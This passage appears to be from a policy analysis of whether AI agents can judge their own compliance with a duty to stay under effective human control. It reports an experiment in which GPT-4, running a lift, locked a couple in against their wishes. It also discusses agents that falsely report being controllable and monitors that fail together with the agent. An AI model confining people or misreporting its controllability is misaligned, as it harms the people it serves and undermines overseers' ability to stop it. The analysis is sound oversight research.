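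Courts also have to explain their decisions. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that AI models cannot reliably do so, because the reasons they give may not be what led to their decisions. For close calls, he would rather have a human "flip the coin so we can argue about it". Accurate reasons matter more under Clause B than under Clause A (the ban on named powers), because companies learn what a standard requires from the written reasons in other companies' cases.

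### Agents that apply the law to themselves

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. They worry about agents that would act as henchmen, willing to commit crimes for whoever gives the orders. They think the law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights. They consider obeying the law especially important for agents that do government work, because officials who want to abuse their power have always needed the cooperation of people who might refuse.

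*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) places this idea within legal alignment, a field that aims to design AI systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods. Kolt describes a start-up whose agents collect data from websites, search patents for product ideas and write forecasts for investors. Without supervision, the agents could break a website's terms of service, infringe a patent or mislead an investor before the founder noticed. An agent that checked the law before each step could prevent this. But Kolt also expects agents to help write and interpret laws, including the laws that govern them, so humans may not remain the only source of the law that agents follow.

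Law-following agents would be regulated parties that settle the content of a law themselves, and they would do so at an unusual time, just before each act. This works reasonably well for Clause A. An agent about to start a copy of itself has to check whether a person has approved it, and a permission system outside the agent can check the same thing. But an agent that read the clause literally would be free to do things the clause fails to cover, such as installing a different company's model on another machine.

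Clause B places its duty on companies, so an agent would have to follow an adapted version, such as "do not operate outside effective human control". It would then have to judge whether people could still stop it. It might lack information about whether the off switch worked or whether anyone was reading the alerts. Even with good information, it might interpret the duty strangely. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 was told that it was running a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, the model decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them after concluding that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

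The most serious problem is that an agent's judgment is least reliable when Clause B matters most. If training has given an agent a goal its developer did not intend, the same fault may lead it to decide that it is under control, or to say so when it knows otherwise. Suppose an agent recognises and avoids 95% of the acts that would breach the duty, and separate monitoring software catches 90% of such acts. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.5% get past both (0.05 × 0.1). If the monitoring software fails whenever the agent does, perhaps because both use the same model, 5% get past both.

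So an agent should not be the final judge of whether it complies with Clause B. It could still serve as an extra safeguard if its developer trained it to stop and ask whenever unsure. He et al. point out that legal systems handle ambiguity with appeals and precedents, which AI training mostly lacks. A company could imitate these by recording how its agents interpret the duty, having people overrule bad interpretations, and giving those decisions to every agent as precedents. These people would then supply the content of the law, but the agents would lose some of the speed that made them attractive.

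### What would settle it

Researchers could answer some of these questions fairly cheaply with better data. Companies that follow SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice could record how much staff time each requirement takes over a year, to replace the invented costs per user with real ones. Researchers could also measure how long technical rules last before regulators have to rewrite them. With the invented costs, a rule for 10 developers has to last at least 14 to 16 months to be worth writing. The 2022 definition of restricted chips lasted almost 13 months. If rules about agents lasted no longer than that, the savings in legal costs would not justify writing them for so few companies, although better behaviour still might.

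To find out whether AI can make standards predictable, researchers could give the fifty agent descriptions proposed earlier to several current models as well as to lawyers, engineers and retired judges. They should include cases on which the judges split, because a confident prediction in those cases would mislead the companies relying on it about how uncertain the outcome is. They should also reword each description without changing the facts, since a prediction that changed with the wording would be of little use to a company planning an agent.

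The proposed exercise with planted breaches could test agents' judgment of themselves. Before the inspectors arrived, researchers would ask the agent in each of the 60 deployments whether people could stop it, and then try to stop it. In half of the deployments, admitting that nobody could stop it would prevent the agent from finishing its task. If agents were right 95% of the time when such an admission would not affect the task, but 60% of the time when it would prevent them from finishing, a regulator should give their assurances very little weight.
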